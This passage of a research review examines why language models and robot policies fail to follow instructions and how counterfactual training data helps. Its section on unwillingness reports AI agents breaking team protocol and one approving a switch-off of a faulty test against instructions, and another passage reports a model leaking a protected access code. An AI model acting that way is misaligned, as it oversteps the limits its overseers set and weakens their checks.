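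Even with the gap, a model that relies on the type of task has no higher loss. The gap strengthens the competing cue, which would make that cue's weight grow faster in the two-weight model of learning. The last column of the table shows that the gap helped less than swapped examples on the two hardest sets. In another model, Gemma-2-9B, it raised the results on those sets from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%.

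The gap worked better against the shortcut that remained after training with swapped examples. Among models trained on the data with swaps, those with a gap of 256 or 512 outperformed those without one on all four sets when extra sentences came first. On ordinary inputs to the same task, Llama's accuracy was 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with a gap of 512, compared with 98% without a gap.

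## Which other causes make a language model fail to follow an instruction?

Language models also fail to follow instructions for reasons unrelated to redundant instructions in training. A model may revert to a familiar task or receive too many instructions to follow. It may also receive conflicting instructions and obey the wrong one, though it is then still responding to an instruction. Its own written reasoning can lead it away from the request, and sometimes it refuses to do the work.

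The output often looks the same in all these cases. To find the cause, one can keep the instruction fixed and change whatever seems to be interfering with it:

| Suspected cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Habit | Replace the familiar task with one that has no usual answer |
| Conflict | Remove the competing instruction |
| Load | Remove most of the other instructions |
| Reasoning | Have the model answer without reasoning first |
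| Unwillingness | Keep the work the same but change its purpose or its possible harm |

If the model then complies, that factor contributed to the failure. For habit, compliance doesn't rule out the mechanism found in robots, because a robot that follows the scene instead of its instructions in one place may still obey them in a scene that was used for several tasks in training.

### Habit

Besides asking models to choose a wrong option on purpose, Farajidizaji and Raina ask for the opposite of a text's sentiment and for twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They define the instruction-following failure rate as

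$$\text{IFFR} = P\big(\hat y^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat y^{\text{s}} = y\big)$$

where $y$ is the right answer to the ordinary question, $\hat y^{\text{s}}$ is the model's answer to the ordinary (standard) request, and $\hat y^{\text{ns}}$ is its answer to the unusual (non-standard) one. If a model gets 80 of 100 ordinary questions right and repeats 60 of those answers when asked for something else, its failure rate is 75%.

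The experiment covered five Qwen3.5 models and three datasets per task. The table shows one dataset for each task: school reading comprehension (RACE-Middle), film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and arithmetic word problems (MultiArith).

| Parameters | Wrong option, RACE-Middle | Opposite sentiment, Rotten Tomatoes | Twice the answer, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
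| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

A model that picked one of four options at random would repeat the right answer 25% of the time, and one that picked a sentiment at random would do so 50% of the time. The smallest model's rates are far above this, so it wasn't just guessing. But the 9-billion-parameter model's 25.1% and 49.9% are no better than random choice, although it answers more than 90% of the ordinary questions correctly. These figures are averages over three wordings of the request, and for film reviews the wordings gave very different results.

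MultiArith is the exception to the improvement with size. The largest model solved 97% of the problems but returned the undoubled answer to 17.7% of those it could solve, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model. (The smallest model solved fewer than 9% of the 180 problems, so its rate rests on about 16 of them.)

The models answered with reasoning turned off. On the multiple-choice questions, only the first token counted, so a model had to find the right option and avoid it in a single step. A small model might be unable to do this even if it interprets the request correctly. Letting it write down the right option before giving its final answer would help to distinguish this inability from habit.

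Even a model that reasons before answering can solve a familiar problem instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle starts with a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and solved the well-known puzzle in which the rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence.

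To exclude simple misreading, Jang and colleagues scored only attempts in which a language model judged that the early part of the response reflected the altered condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B met this criterion in 84% of attempts without reasoning and 96% with it, but its accuracy on those attempts fell from 74% without reasoning to 38% with it. Accuracy fell from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stayed at about 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

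These models noticed the condition but often reinterpreted it or dismissed it as a typo, which is sometimes reasonable, since people do misquote famous puzzles. Jang and colleagues therefore tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B to take the problem as written. The best hint raised the score on altered competition problems from 33% to 45%, so distrust of the input was probably only part of the cause. Cutting the reasoning short raised the score on the altered problems to 54%, but lowered it on the original problems from 75% to 31%.

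Newer models still lean towards their defaults, though much less than the smallest Qwen models. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 frontier models on coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. It identified default behaviour by running nine models on tasks without a given rule, and used existing hand-made labels where this evidence was missing.

All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed the defaults, with accuracy averaging 5.8 percentage points below their overall accuracy. These rules account for about half of the verdicts, so the gap between them and the other rules is about 12 points. The number of rules can't easily explain this gap, because both kinds appeared in the same long lists.

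A language model helped to decide most verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample, which makes the exact levels uncertain. Where software alone checked the rules, accuracy on the opposing rules was 13.1 points below overall accuracy, so the judge didn't create the effect. But even on opposing rules, the models complied 66% to 79% of the time. A model that simply followed its defaults should have done much worse. (*ReFormBench* (2026) identifies defaults more precisely for formatting rules, by checking each model's own unconstrained answer to the same question.)

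In *MultiVerse* (November 2026), Yang, Gun and colleagues tested agents on errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. Some tasks included instructions to depart from the agent's usual behaviour, for example by taking actions in a particular order. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the agent achieved the right result but broke an instruction. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because annotators had added instructions until a reference model failed.

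The models' ranking depends on the kind of instruction, perhaps because the models have different defaults. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the rules about when to ask for clarification, the lowest rate of the 12 models. Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at following rules about order, and GLM 5.2 was best with rules about procedure.

In other tasks, the agent needed information that only the user had, and the prompt told it to ask for anything it couldn't find in the apps. Agents ended 29.5% of these attempts without getting a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of the attempts without a reply succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those with one. Some agents may not have realised that anything was missing, in which case they weren't disregarding the instruction. The software that runs the model also affected whether it asked. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the user when it ran in a simple loop, but under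 OpenClaw, a popular agent program, it made more than 150 tool calls searching for information that only the user could provide.

### Conflict

When two instructions conflict, a model that follows one has to break the other. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with pairs of incompatible constraints, such as all capitals and all lowercase. They put the constraint with priority in the system message and the other in the user's message.

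Given a single constraint, the six models satisfied it in 74.8% to 90.8% of responses. When two constraints conflicted, the models' average rates of following only the one with priority ranged from 9.6% to 45.8%. So the models could follow either constraint alone, but the system message didn't reliably determine which one they followed in a conflict. Some responses mixed the two, for example by giving a text in both languages, and were counted as following neither. These results are from an older generation of models, such as GPT-4o.

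Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, use newer models' written reasoning to find where models fail when instructions conflict. A model can miss one of the instructions, notice both but misjudge which has priority, or judge the priority correctly and still give the wrong answer. The researchers varied the difficulty by placing zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the system instruction and the user's conflicting request.

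When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed to follow formatting rules, it had mostly misjudged which instruction took priority if nothing separated the competing instructions. As the distance between them grew, it more often missed the system instruction altogether. In tests involving protected information, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came after it had reached the right decision in its reasoning.

In one example of this kind, the system message contained a secret access code and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model's written reasoning included the rule that the code must not appear, but the pseudocode contained it anyway. Similarly, in π0.5, the tokens for an object's name located the object after it had been moved, but the arm still reached for its old place. In both networks, the relevant information was present but didn't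 control the output. However, written reasoning isn't a complete record of what produces an answer, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as evidence.

A separate experiment by Kariyappa and Suh shows that a model can stop following an instruction it can still retrieve. The system message told Gemma 4 to respond only in English, and the final user message asked for French. The model stayed in English 61.7% of the time with one unrelated exchange between the two messages, but never with eight. When asked whether the final message conflicted with an earlier instruction, the model identified the conflict almost every time, even when more exchanges separated the messages.

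### Load

A model that follows every instruction in a short list may break several in a long one. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that software could check. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules.

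| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of essays that satisfied every rule. At 80 rules, three models produced no such essays, Gemini Flash produced three, and Qwen 27B produced one.

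Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a model follows each of $N$ rules independently with probability $q$, it follows all of them with probability $q^N$. Claude Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules corresponds to $q \approx 0.994$. At that rate, 77% of its essays should have followed every rule with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures were 23.8% and zero, so longer lists also made the model less reliable on individual rules. The rules may have interfered with one another too, since dozens of required words had to fit within the same word count.

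Gemini Flash sometimes failed differently. When given 40 or more rules in prose or a table, it often returned what looked like the end of an internal check of the rules instead of an essay. This output doesn't suggest that the model gave the rules too little attention.

Adding constraints can also make a model worse at the task itself. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added five constraints that its solution already met, such as requirements about its length or method. With these constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems on average, and GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3%.

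Some of these losses would have occurred without the constraints. When Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding constraints, six models solved 93% to 98% of them again. With the constraints, the same six solved 87% to 91%. The models also attended more to the constraints in failed attempts than in successful ones, so the added instructions seem to have had too much influence rather than too little.

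### Reasoning

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 of 14 models satisfied fewer constraints when asked to reason step by step before answering. The prompts came from IFEval, a test with simple constraints that software can check. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%.

Reasoning made models better at producing valid JSON and at meeting precise requirements, such as using a rare letter six times. But it also made them more likely to exceed word limits or add helpful material that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a text that was supposed to be entirely in another language. With reasoning, models attended less to the constraints while writing their answers.

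This is compatible with the result of Qi and colleagues, because the two papers count different errors. Li and colleagues count broken constraints, which tend to occur when the model gives the constraints too little attention. Qi and colleagues count wrong solutions, which tend to occur when the constraints get too much attention. In both cases, attention may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

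A later experiment shows that reasoning can remove a failure or make it nearly universal, depending on the model. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave models false definitions of familiar Mandarin words, such as "apple" for the word meaning "programmer", and asked for English translations. Some prompts told the model to use the definition, and others told it to rely on its own knowledge and ignore any new rule.

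When told to ignore the definition, GPT-5.5 used it in 29% of translations without reasoning and in none with reasoning. With reasoning, it used the definition more than 99% of the time under the other instructions, so its translations depended almost entirely on the instruction in the prompt.

Two Qwen3 models did the opposite. With reasoning enabled, the 8-billion-parameter model used the supplied definition in 98.6% of all translations. One in five prompts told it to ignore the definition. Even if all the exceptions came from those prompts, the model still used the definition in at least 93% of them. Changing the instruction from "use it" to "ignore it" therefore made little difference, so the model was ignoring its instruction in the sense used for robots.

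### Unwillingness and judgement

A model that refuses a request is responding to what the request says, so refusal isn't insensitivity. Models can also break a rule because they judge that it doesn't apply. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated resuscitation in which a surgeon wants the model to give a shock while a guide wire is still in the patient's vein. Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, refused. But in 89% of their runs they then ordered someone to pull out the wire so they could give the shock, which the team's protocol also forbade.

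In a coding task, Claude Opus 5.5 three times approved a teammate's decision to switch off a faulty test, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. When switching off a check could have harmed someone, it refused every time. Its decision depended on the likely consequences of breaking the rule, which it would have had no reason to consider if it had failed to take in the rule.

### Which of these failures resemble the robots'?

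In the clearest robot cases, the scene predicted the task in training, and the policy learned to act on the scene instead of the instruction. Load and unwillingness can cause failures without such a cue. A model given many rules can lose track of the eightieth even if every rule mattered in training, and an unwilling model responds to the request's meaning. Most conflicts between instructions don't require such a cue either, because the model is still following one of the instructions. The exception is a model that learned from uniform examples to recognise the governing instruction by its type or position, as in the role-separation experiments.

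Habit is the cause that most resembles the failure in robot policies. An exam question nearly always comes with a request for the right answer, just as a particular table in a robot's training data may always come with a request for the mug. But this similarity doesn't prove that the cause is the same. The five Qwen3.5 models share an architecture and a post-training recipe, so redundant requests alone can't explain why the failure rate fell so sharply with size. Smaller models may have learned the shortcut more strongly, or they may be less able to carry out an unusual request in one step. Farajidizaji and Raina point out that their measure can show when models fail but can't be used to determine why.

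Wu's Qwen models are just as hard to classify. When a training prompt supplies a definition, the model is probably almost always meant to use it, so an instruction to do so would be redundant. That could explain the Qwen models' behaviour, but the experiment didn't vary the training data, and GPT-5.5 may have been trained on many similar prompts.

A controlled experiment could test whether redundant instructions in training cause the habit. Two copies of a model would train on the same exam questions. One would always be asked for the right answer, while the other would sometimes be asked to translate the question or name its topic instead. Neither would practise choosing wrong options. If the copy with varied requests were then better at choosing a wrong option on demand, redundant instructions would be at least part of the cause.

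## Which changes to the training data make policies follow instructions?

If a policy ignores its instructions because each scene came with only one, the obvious remedy is to record several instructions in the same scene, each with its own action. Suppose all 100 recordings at the first table come with a request for the mug. Ignoring the request then costs nothing in training, however many more such recordings the operator adds. If the operator fetches the bowl on request in five of the 100, the instruction carries up to 0.286 bits about the next movement at the moment of choice. With fifty, it carries up to 1 bit. Adding more of the old recordings to this mixed set would undo part of the gain. After 900 further requests for the mug, the fifty bowl recordings would make up 5% of the data, and the figure would be back at 0.286 bits. (Showing the rare recordings more often, as the balanced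 batches for early driving networks did, restores their share, but there have to be some to repeat.)

Rewording the instructions doesn't help on its own. If half the requests say "fetch the mug" and half say "bring me the cup", $H(C \mid O)$ rises to 1 bit, but the movement is always the same, so $I(A;C \mid O)$ stays at zero.

Even a full bit doesn't rule out the instruction shortcut, which only recordings with the objects in other places contradict.

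### Breaking the link between viewpoint and task

Xing and colleagues built small datasets in LIBERO to test how the make-up of a dataset affects the shortcut. Each dataset had two halves, which differed in both the range of camera angles and the set of bowl positions. After training, they tested the policies with the bowl positions of one half filmed from the camera angles of the other. People watched videos of the trials and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none.

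The experiments varied the width of each range of angles, the distance between the two ranges, and the number (one to five) and layout of bowl positions in each half. Widening the ranges, moving them closer together and adding positions all weakened the shortcut in π0 and in MiniVLA, a smaller VLA. As the data improved, the policies first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to complete the task.

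These simulated tests are better evidence about viewpoints than about language. Xing and colleagues had removed the second bowl from the scene, so the image always showed where to reach, and a policy could succeed without its instruction. One of the three policies, Diffusion Policy, had no language input, and it too improved when the viewpoints were changed, though not when bowl positions were added.

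Variety can also make policies rely more on the shortcut. When the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, each of ten tasks had its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint alone identified the task, and MiniVLA's success on the crossed pairs fell to zero.

Xing and colleagues' test on a real arm did require the instruction, because a tissue bag and a snack bag lay on the table together. π0 was trained on 20 demonstrations of the tissue bag request, filmed only from the left camera, and 20 of the snack bag request, filmed only from the right. Xing and colleagues then tried two additions to the data. The first was a set of demonstrations of putting a third object, some paper, in a basket, filmed from both cameras. The second used ZeroNVS, an image-generation model, to redraw every image from the opposite camera's viewpoint.

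| Training data | Shortcut score, crossed pairs | Success, crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

These figures are rough because each condition had only ten trials, but the third object clearly helped. This is surprising because, even with its recordings, a policy could fit all the data by fetching the tissue bag from the left view and the snack bag from the right view whenever the instruction doesn't ask for the paper. Minimising the loss therefore didn't require π0 to follow the crossed requests. Perhaps a network that already uses the instruction to recognise requests for paper needs to learn little more to use it for the other objects.

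In a further experiment, Xing and colleagues edited the objects instead of the viewpoint. The original data paired a banana with one camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the other camera and a bare table. Software cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a different object in its place and put the original object elsewhere. On the real arm, the edits lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25.

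### Simulating the drives that did not happen

A recorded drive contains one trajectory for each moment, and a label describing it gives the network little information beyond the camera image. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore computed other trajectories for the same image. They call the method Action Dreaming because the car never follows these trajectories.

Suppose the recorded car is driving straight ahead in the right lane. The software shifts the intended path into the left lane, and a controller works out the steering needed to follow it. A bicycle model, which treats the car as having one steered wheel and one fixed wheel, then calculates where the car would be at each time step. The software replays the other vehicles' recorded movements for ten time steps and checks whether the new path hits any of them. The new training example combines the old image with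 the instruction to change lanes and a trajectory into the left lane.

Other instructions tell the car to speed up, slow down, reach a given speed or drive towards an object such as a traffic cone. Some are deliberately dangerous, since nothing in ordinary driving would lead a car to aim at a cone. Renz and colleagues added a flag to the prompt so that the car would not obey these dangerous instructions on the road. The network has to produce the requested trajectory when the flag is on and reject unsafe requests when it is off. Half of the training samples were ordinary expert driving and half were dreamed.

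Adding dreamed data raised the share of instructions the network followed from 28.22% to 72.96% in a town that none of the dreamed examples came from. (The separate results for the five kinds of instruction give a starting figure of 24.5%.) The comparison network, which had learned only the simulator's own navigation commands, followed 56% of the requests to speed up but 3% of the requests to change lanes. The dreamed data didn't make ordinary driving worse. On a standard set of routes, the car succeeded 67.3% of the time with it and 64.9% without it, a difference within the variation between training runs.

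The 72.96% comes from a lenient test in which the flag was on, the network planned without driving, and a lane change counted as a success if the planned end point was nearer to the requested lane than to the expert's position. In the stricter driving tests of *Language2Drive*, the same system almost never followed both instructions in an opposite pair, though many of those instructions were unlike the dreamed ones. *Language2Drive* endorses the idea behind Action Dreaming but says controlled training comparisons are needed to establish how much of the failure comes from reliance on the scene.

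Replaying traffic takes little compute, but the replayed drivers don't react when the car cuts in front of them. *BranchDrive* (2026) runs every candidate action in the simulator from the same starting situation and records the resulting drive. Someone would still have to add language instructions to these drives. For recordings from real roads, which can't be rerun this way, *Cartender* (2026) constructs alternative pairs of instruction and trajectory without a simulator, though its checks don't guarantee that a trajectory is fully feasible in the scene. *Vega* (2026) reports a dataset of around 100,000 driving scenes with diverse instructions and matching trajectories.

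### Letting a simpler policy supply the actions

Robots outside a simulator need another source of alternative actions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to propose what else the robot could have done, and a small policy to generate the corresponding movement.

They applied this to recordings of wheeled robots. Software cut each recording into segments and labelled each segment with one of six atomic commands (turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward, stop), based only on how far the robot had turned or travelled. A small network learned to carry out these commands while avoiding obstacles. At the boundaries between segments, where the robot could plausibly have done something else, they gave the images to Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, where the robot had turned right into a hallway, Gemini might propose the instruction "go to the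 door" together with the atomic command "turn left". The small network then produced the next eight steps of a left turn, which became a new ending for the recording.

The small policy is less likely to ignore its own commands because the software derived each command from the movement itself. Glossop and colleagues also use the atomic commands to argue that the new data are informative. Let $C_a$ be the atomic command. Since it depends only on the action, it can't carry more information about the instruction than the action does, so

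$$I(A;C \mid O) \ge H(C_a \mid O) - H(C_a \mid C,O)$$

If an image has four equally common atomic commands and each instruction determines which one applies, the right-hand side of the bound is 2 bits. Glossop and colleagues therefore aim for many different commands per image and a single command per instruction, though they describe the link between the bound and their procedure as heuristic.

The final navigation dataset contained about 16,000 recordings, 65,000 labels for what the robots had done and 86,000 counterfactual endings. The researchers trained one VLA on all of it and an otherwise identical one without the endings. They tested both on a robot in office hallways, a kitchen and a park, using 27 instructions such as moving along a wall or going to the left of an object. Adding the endings raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The VLA trained without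 them navigated well but largely ignored its instructions, and it did best on those where avoiding collisions was enough, such as moving between rows of chairs.

For a robot arm, they generated about 500,000 alternatives from 60,000 recordings in the Bridge dataset. For example, if the original task was to put the corn in the pot and a plate was also in view, an alternative could be to put the corn on the plate. Success doubled on tasks with several plausible objects or destinations in view. Without such distractors, both VLAs did about equally well, as expected when the scene alone reveals the task.

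These gains came even though the counterfactual labels were noisy. Eleven people checked a sample and judged about 70% of the labels correct. Many of the faulty endings would probably have led to a collision, but they can still turn the robot in the direction the instruction names, which may be why the errors mattered so little.

### Teaching a policy to switch partway through

The endings in *CAST* last only eight steps and have no camera images of what the robot would have seen along the way. These limits matter for a policy that starts the right task but stops responding to new instructions once it is moving. ReSteer, which Chen and colleagues developed alongside their steerability tests, creates complete transitions from one task to another.

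It first uses the information estimate from those tests to find states where the instruction has little effect on the planned movement. For example, if the arm is reaching for a bowl in such a state, the software picks another task, such as closing the oven, and searches its demonstrations for the nearest state at the same stage (before grasping, carrying or placing). It moves the arm in a straight line to that state, and the policy then continues under the new instruction. If the task succeeds, the whole movement becomes training data for "close the oven", starting from a state that had previously led only to the bowl.

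After training the policy on these transitions, the researchers switch its instruction during many runs, keep only the runs in which it completes the new task, and train it further on those runs. The filter is essential because it discards runs in which the policy ignores the switch and completes the old task. This further training can only strengthen switches that already work sometimes, so it depends on the constructed transitions to make the hardest switches possible.

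In LIBERO's Goal suite, π0.5 had completed 40% of the tasks requested midway. The constructed transitions alone improved its steerability by 8.8 percentage points, and the full method improved it by 11. Chen and colleagues also trained a version in the style of *CAST* on only the opening of each transition. This version also improved, but by less, which suggests that the rest of the transition matters.

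The gain was larger in a real kitchen scene with four tasks. π0.5 followed 33% of switches after training on ordinary demonstrations and 73% with ReSteer, or 2.2 times as many. (For five particular switches, the averages were higher, 40% and 93%, but the ratio was nearly the same.) The average success rate on single tasks fell from 90% to 85%. Chen and colleagues had to collect the transitions by physically resetting the arm to chosen states. The extra practice that followed was optional on the real robot.

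Choosing states by the information estimate made a smaller difference. For the switch from closing the oven to putting a bowl in the sink, 50 transitions chosen this way gave 80% success, compared with 75% for 50 chosen at random.

### Sources of new actions, costs and unseen instructions

| Method | Source of the new actions | Main cost | Hardest test of generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third object (Xing and colleagues) | Human operator | New demonstrations | Known requests from the other camera |
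| Action Dreaming (Renz and colleagues) | Simple model of the car's motion | Saved positions of all traffic | Known kinds of instruction in another town |
| *CAST* (Glossop and colleagues) | Small learned policy | Many queries to a large model, and noisy labels | Free-form instructions in new places |
| ReSteer (Chen and colleagues) | Straight-line motion, then the policy itself | Robot runs, simulated or real | Switches between known tasks |

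The success rates aren't comparable across these methods because each test used different machines, tasks and criteria. But each method is limited by where it gets its actions. An operator can demonstrate anything but has to spend time on each switch from one task to another, and ten tasks allow 90 switches. Action Dreaming needs a record of where everything was, which a simulator provides automatically but a real street does not. CAST needs neither new recordings nor a simulator, but its small policy can only recombine movements the robots already made. ReSteer's stages assume tasks built around picking things up and putting them down.

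ReSteer provides the most direct evidence that the benefit extends beyond the switches used in training. Chen and colleagues trained one version on only 20 of the 90 switches, and its success rose by 3.9 points on those and 3.7 points on the other 70. The policy apparently learned something general about responding to a switch, although the effect was small and the policy already knew every task involved.

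*CAST* covers a wider range of language, with test instructions that described objects and places in free form. The instructions called for familiar turns and approaches, though their wording could be new. The network also had to be able to use the wider vocabulary. A smaller network without a pretrained vision-language model, trained on the same data, could go to named objects but struggled with complex instructions.

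No method taught a wholly new manoeuvre. Renz and colleagues' car couldn't follow the instruction "Do a U-Turn", which it had never seen in training. Counterfactual data encourage a policy to use its instruction, but it still has to learn what each instruction means and how to carry it out.

### How synthetic pairs can introduce new shortcuts

Training on generated images can teach a network to tell them from real ones instead of following the instruction, and ordinary training scores can't reveal this. In the viewpoint experiment with the two bags, every real image from the left camera was paired with the tissue bag, and every generated left-hand image with the snack bag. If the generator leaves faint traces, a network can fit both sets by learning to recognise them. On the robot all images are real, so whenever the network saw the left camera's view it would fetch the tissue bag, whatever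 the instruction said. Xing and colleagues mention artefacts as a concern but don't test for this problem, which might explain some of the shortcuts that remained after their augmentation. Passing the real images through the generator as well would remove the cue, because the traces would then appear with both requests.

Action Dreaming and *CAST* avoid this problem by changing only the instruction and the action, leaving the image untouched. With Action Dreaming, a car trained with a flag may learn to depend on it, and the reported success rate is for tests with the flag on. *CAST* has no images from the new paths, which may explain why the robot often failed to return to its task after someone walked in front of it. In morning light, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% when this happened.

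Label errors are another risk, especially systematic ones. *Commit2Drive* (2026) pairs every admissible decision in a driving scene with a trajectory, and warns that a model also learns the contradictions in its annotations. The paper therefore uses a vision-language model to check the labels for whether a decision contradicts the scene and whether an alternative is safe and legal.

Removing one cue from the training data can leave another in place, as happened when language models were trained on swapped system and user messages. Similarly, a robot dataset that includes every request at every table could still leave the objects' positions as a cue.

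### Recording instructions before the action

Real instructions avoid the artefacts of synthetic ones, but their timing also matters. In most driving datasets with language, an annotator or a program wrote the text after seeing the drive. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer call these labels retrospective. They call an instruction prospective if it comes before the action, as when a passenger speaks before a turn without knowing how it will go.

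A label written after the drive can't have influenced the driver, but a policy trained on it may still learn to respond to instructions. Unlike someone giving directions during the drive, an annotator may mention things that only became visible later, and has to invent the time when the instruction would have been given. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded when instructions were actually given, logging 60 drives guided by Google Maps, with 406 spoken prompts. They treated each prompt as active from the end of the sentence until the driver completed the manoeuvre. On separate drives, a passenger gave the directions. At 87 manoeuvres that both the passenger and the app announced, the passenger said things like "right here" 44% of the time and never gave a distance, while the app gave one 34% of the time.

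Training four driving VLAs on the app-guided drives cut their errors in predicting the passenger-guided drives by 23% to 59%. Much of this improvement depended little on the instructions. Alpamayo 1.5's average error over three seconds fell from 1.89 to 0.78 metres, and was 0.77 metres when the researchers removed the instruction.

A better measure is how much more often a model plans a requested alternative than it would with no instruction. For Alpamayo 2 Super, this gain rose from 8 to 31 percentage points at 15 metres from the stop line, and from 2 to 18 points at 5 metres. It rose by only one or two points for Alpamayo 1.5, and hardly changed for Qwen-Drive when given only the sentence. Four people have labelled the recordings retrospectively, but Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have yet to compare models trained on the two kinds of label, so their results don't yet show that prospective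 instructions are better.

Timing the instructions well also can't replace varying them. Each recorded moment still has one instruction and one trajectory, and if drivers usually go the same way at a junction, a policy can still predict the turn from the scene. The same researchers addressed this in their test data by having a computer choose at random among the legal manoeuvres at 321 encounters with real intersections. It announced each choice after the car had cleared the previous intersection. Three manoeuvres were legal in 145 encounters and two in the rest. If every legal manoeuvre was equally likely, the instruction carried an average of 1.26 bits of information that the policy couldn't get from the view of the junction. Planning training drives the same way would provide real images, real trajectories and instructions that the driver had to hear to know where to go.

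## What can be done without collecting new data?

Laboratories already have more than a million robot recordings, many from scenes that suggest the task, and repeating them with varied instructions would be expensive. Several groups have tried to use the existing data to make policies follow instructions better. Some change how the network is trained, and others correct the trained network's output as the robot runs.

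### Rewarding what the image doesn't reveal

LangForce is a training method that starts from Bayes' rule, which splits the policy into two factors:

$$\pi(a \mid o, c) = p(a \mid o)\,\frac{p(c \mid a, o)}{p(c \mid o)}$$

The first factor is the vision-only policy. The second measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. If requests for the mug and the bowl are equally common at a table, and the arm's movement reveals which one the user made, the probability of a right guess rises from 1/2 to 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, or 1 bit on a log scale. At a table where every request is for the mug, both probabilities are 1, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero.

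*LangForce* adds this log ratio to the training objective to reward actions that carry information about the instruction. To estimate the two factors, it relies on the fact that each token in its pretrained backbone, Qwen3-VL, can draw only on earlier tokens. The method adds 64 learned query tokens and passes only their internal states to the network that produces movements. In one branch, the queries come after the image but before the instruction, so they can't use the instruction. In the other, they come after both. The branches share a backbone, and the robot runs only the second, so the method adds no computation after training.

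The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{with}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{without}} - 0.1\,\big[\log p(c \mid o, q) - \log p(c \mid o)\big]$$

where the first two terms are the errors in predicting the expert's action with and without the instruction, and $q$ stands for the query states in the branch without it. The error without the instruction adjusts only the action network. This keeps it from teaching the backbone the shortcut.

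After training on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, the ordinary policy succeeded in 55.2% of SimplerEnv trials and the LangForce version in 66.5%. Most of the improvement came from two of the four tasks. The success rate rose from 54.2% to 79.2% for putting an eggplant in a basket, and from 50.0% to 63.8% for putting a carrot on a plate. On the RoboCasa household tasks, the average success rate rose from 47.8% to 52.6%.

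The likelihood ratio accounts for less than half of the gain on SimplerEnv. Query tokens alone raised success to 57.5%, and adding the second branch without the ratio raised it to 61.3%. Adding the ratio contributed the remaining 5.2 points.

It is also unclear why the ratio helps. The derivation concerns what the action reveals about the instruction, but the loss uses $q$ in place of the action, and in that branch $q$ depends only on the image. It can't contain anything about the instruction that the image doesn't. If the estimate of $p(c \mid o)$ were exact, the bracketed term could therefore never average more than zero, however well the policy followed its instructions. The benefit isn't simply practice at guessing instructions from images, since a version with a separate loss for that reached only 56.9%. (Asked what an LLM is, that version told the user to pick up the broccoli and place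 it to the right of the blue brush. The LangForce version could still hold an ordinary text conversation.)

*LangForce* also reports that its model is worse than the ordinary model at predicting the instruction from the image in LIBERO's Goal suite, with a loss of 9.47 nats per word fragment compared with 8.51. It interprets this as a sign that the model recognises the scene's ambiguity. But with ten equally common tasks and one sentence for each, the true uncertainty is only 2.3 nats for the entire sentence. Both losses are far above that, so the higher one isn't evidence of a better estimate.

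### Making the scene an unreliable clue

Task scrubbing, the method Gerigk and colleagues propose, interferes with the visual cue while the network is learning. A small classifier tries to name the task from the average of the image tokens. Normally, training would adjust the visual layers to help the classifier. Here a gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the correction on its way back, so the classifier gets better at finding the task in the image while the visual layers change to make this harder. The total loss is

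$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the interference.

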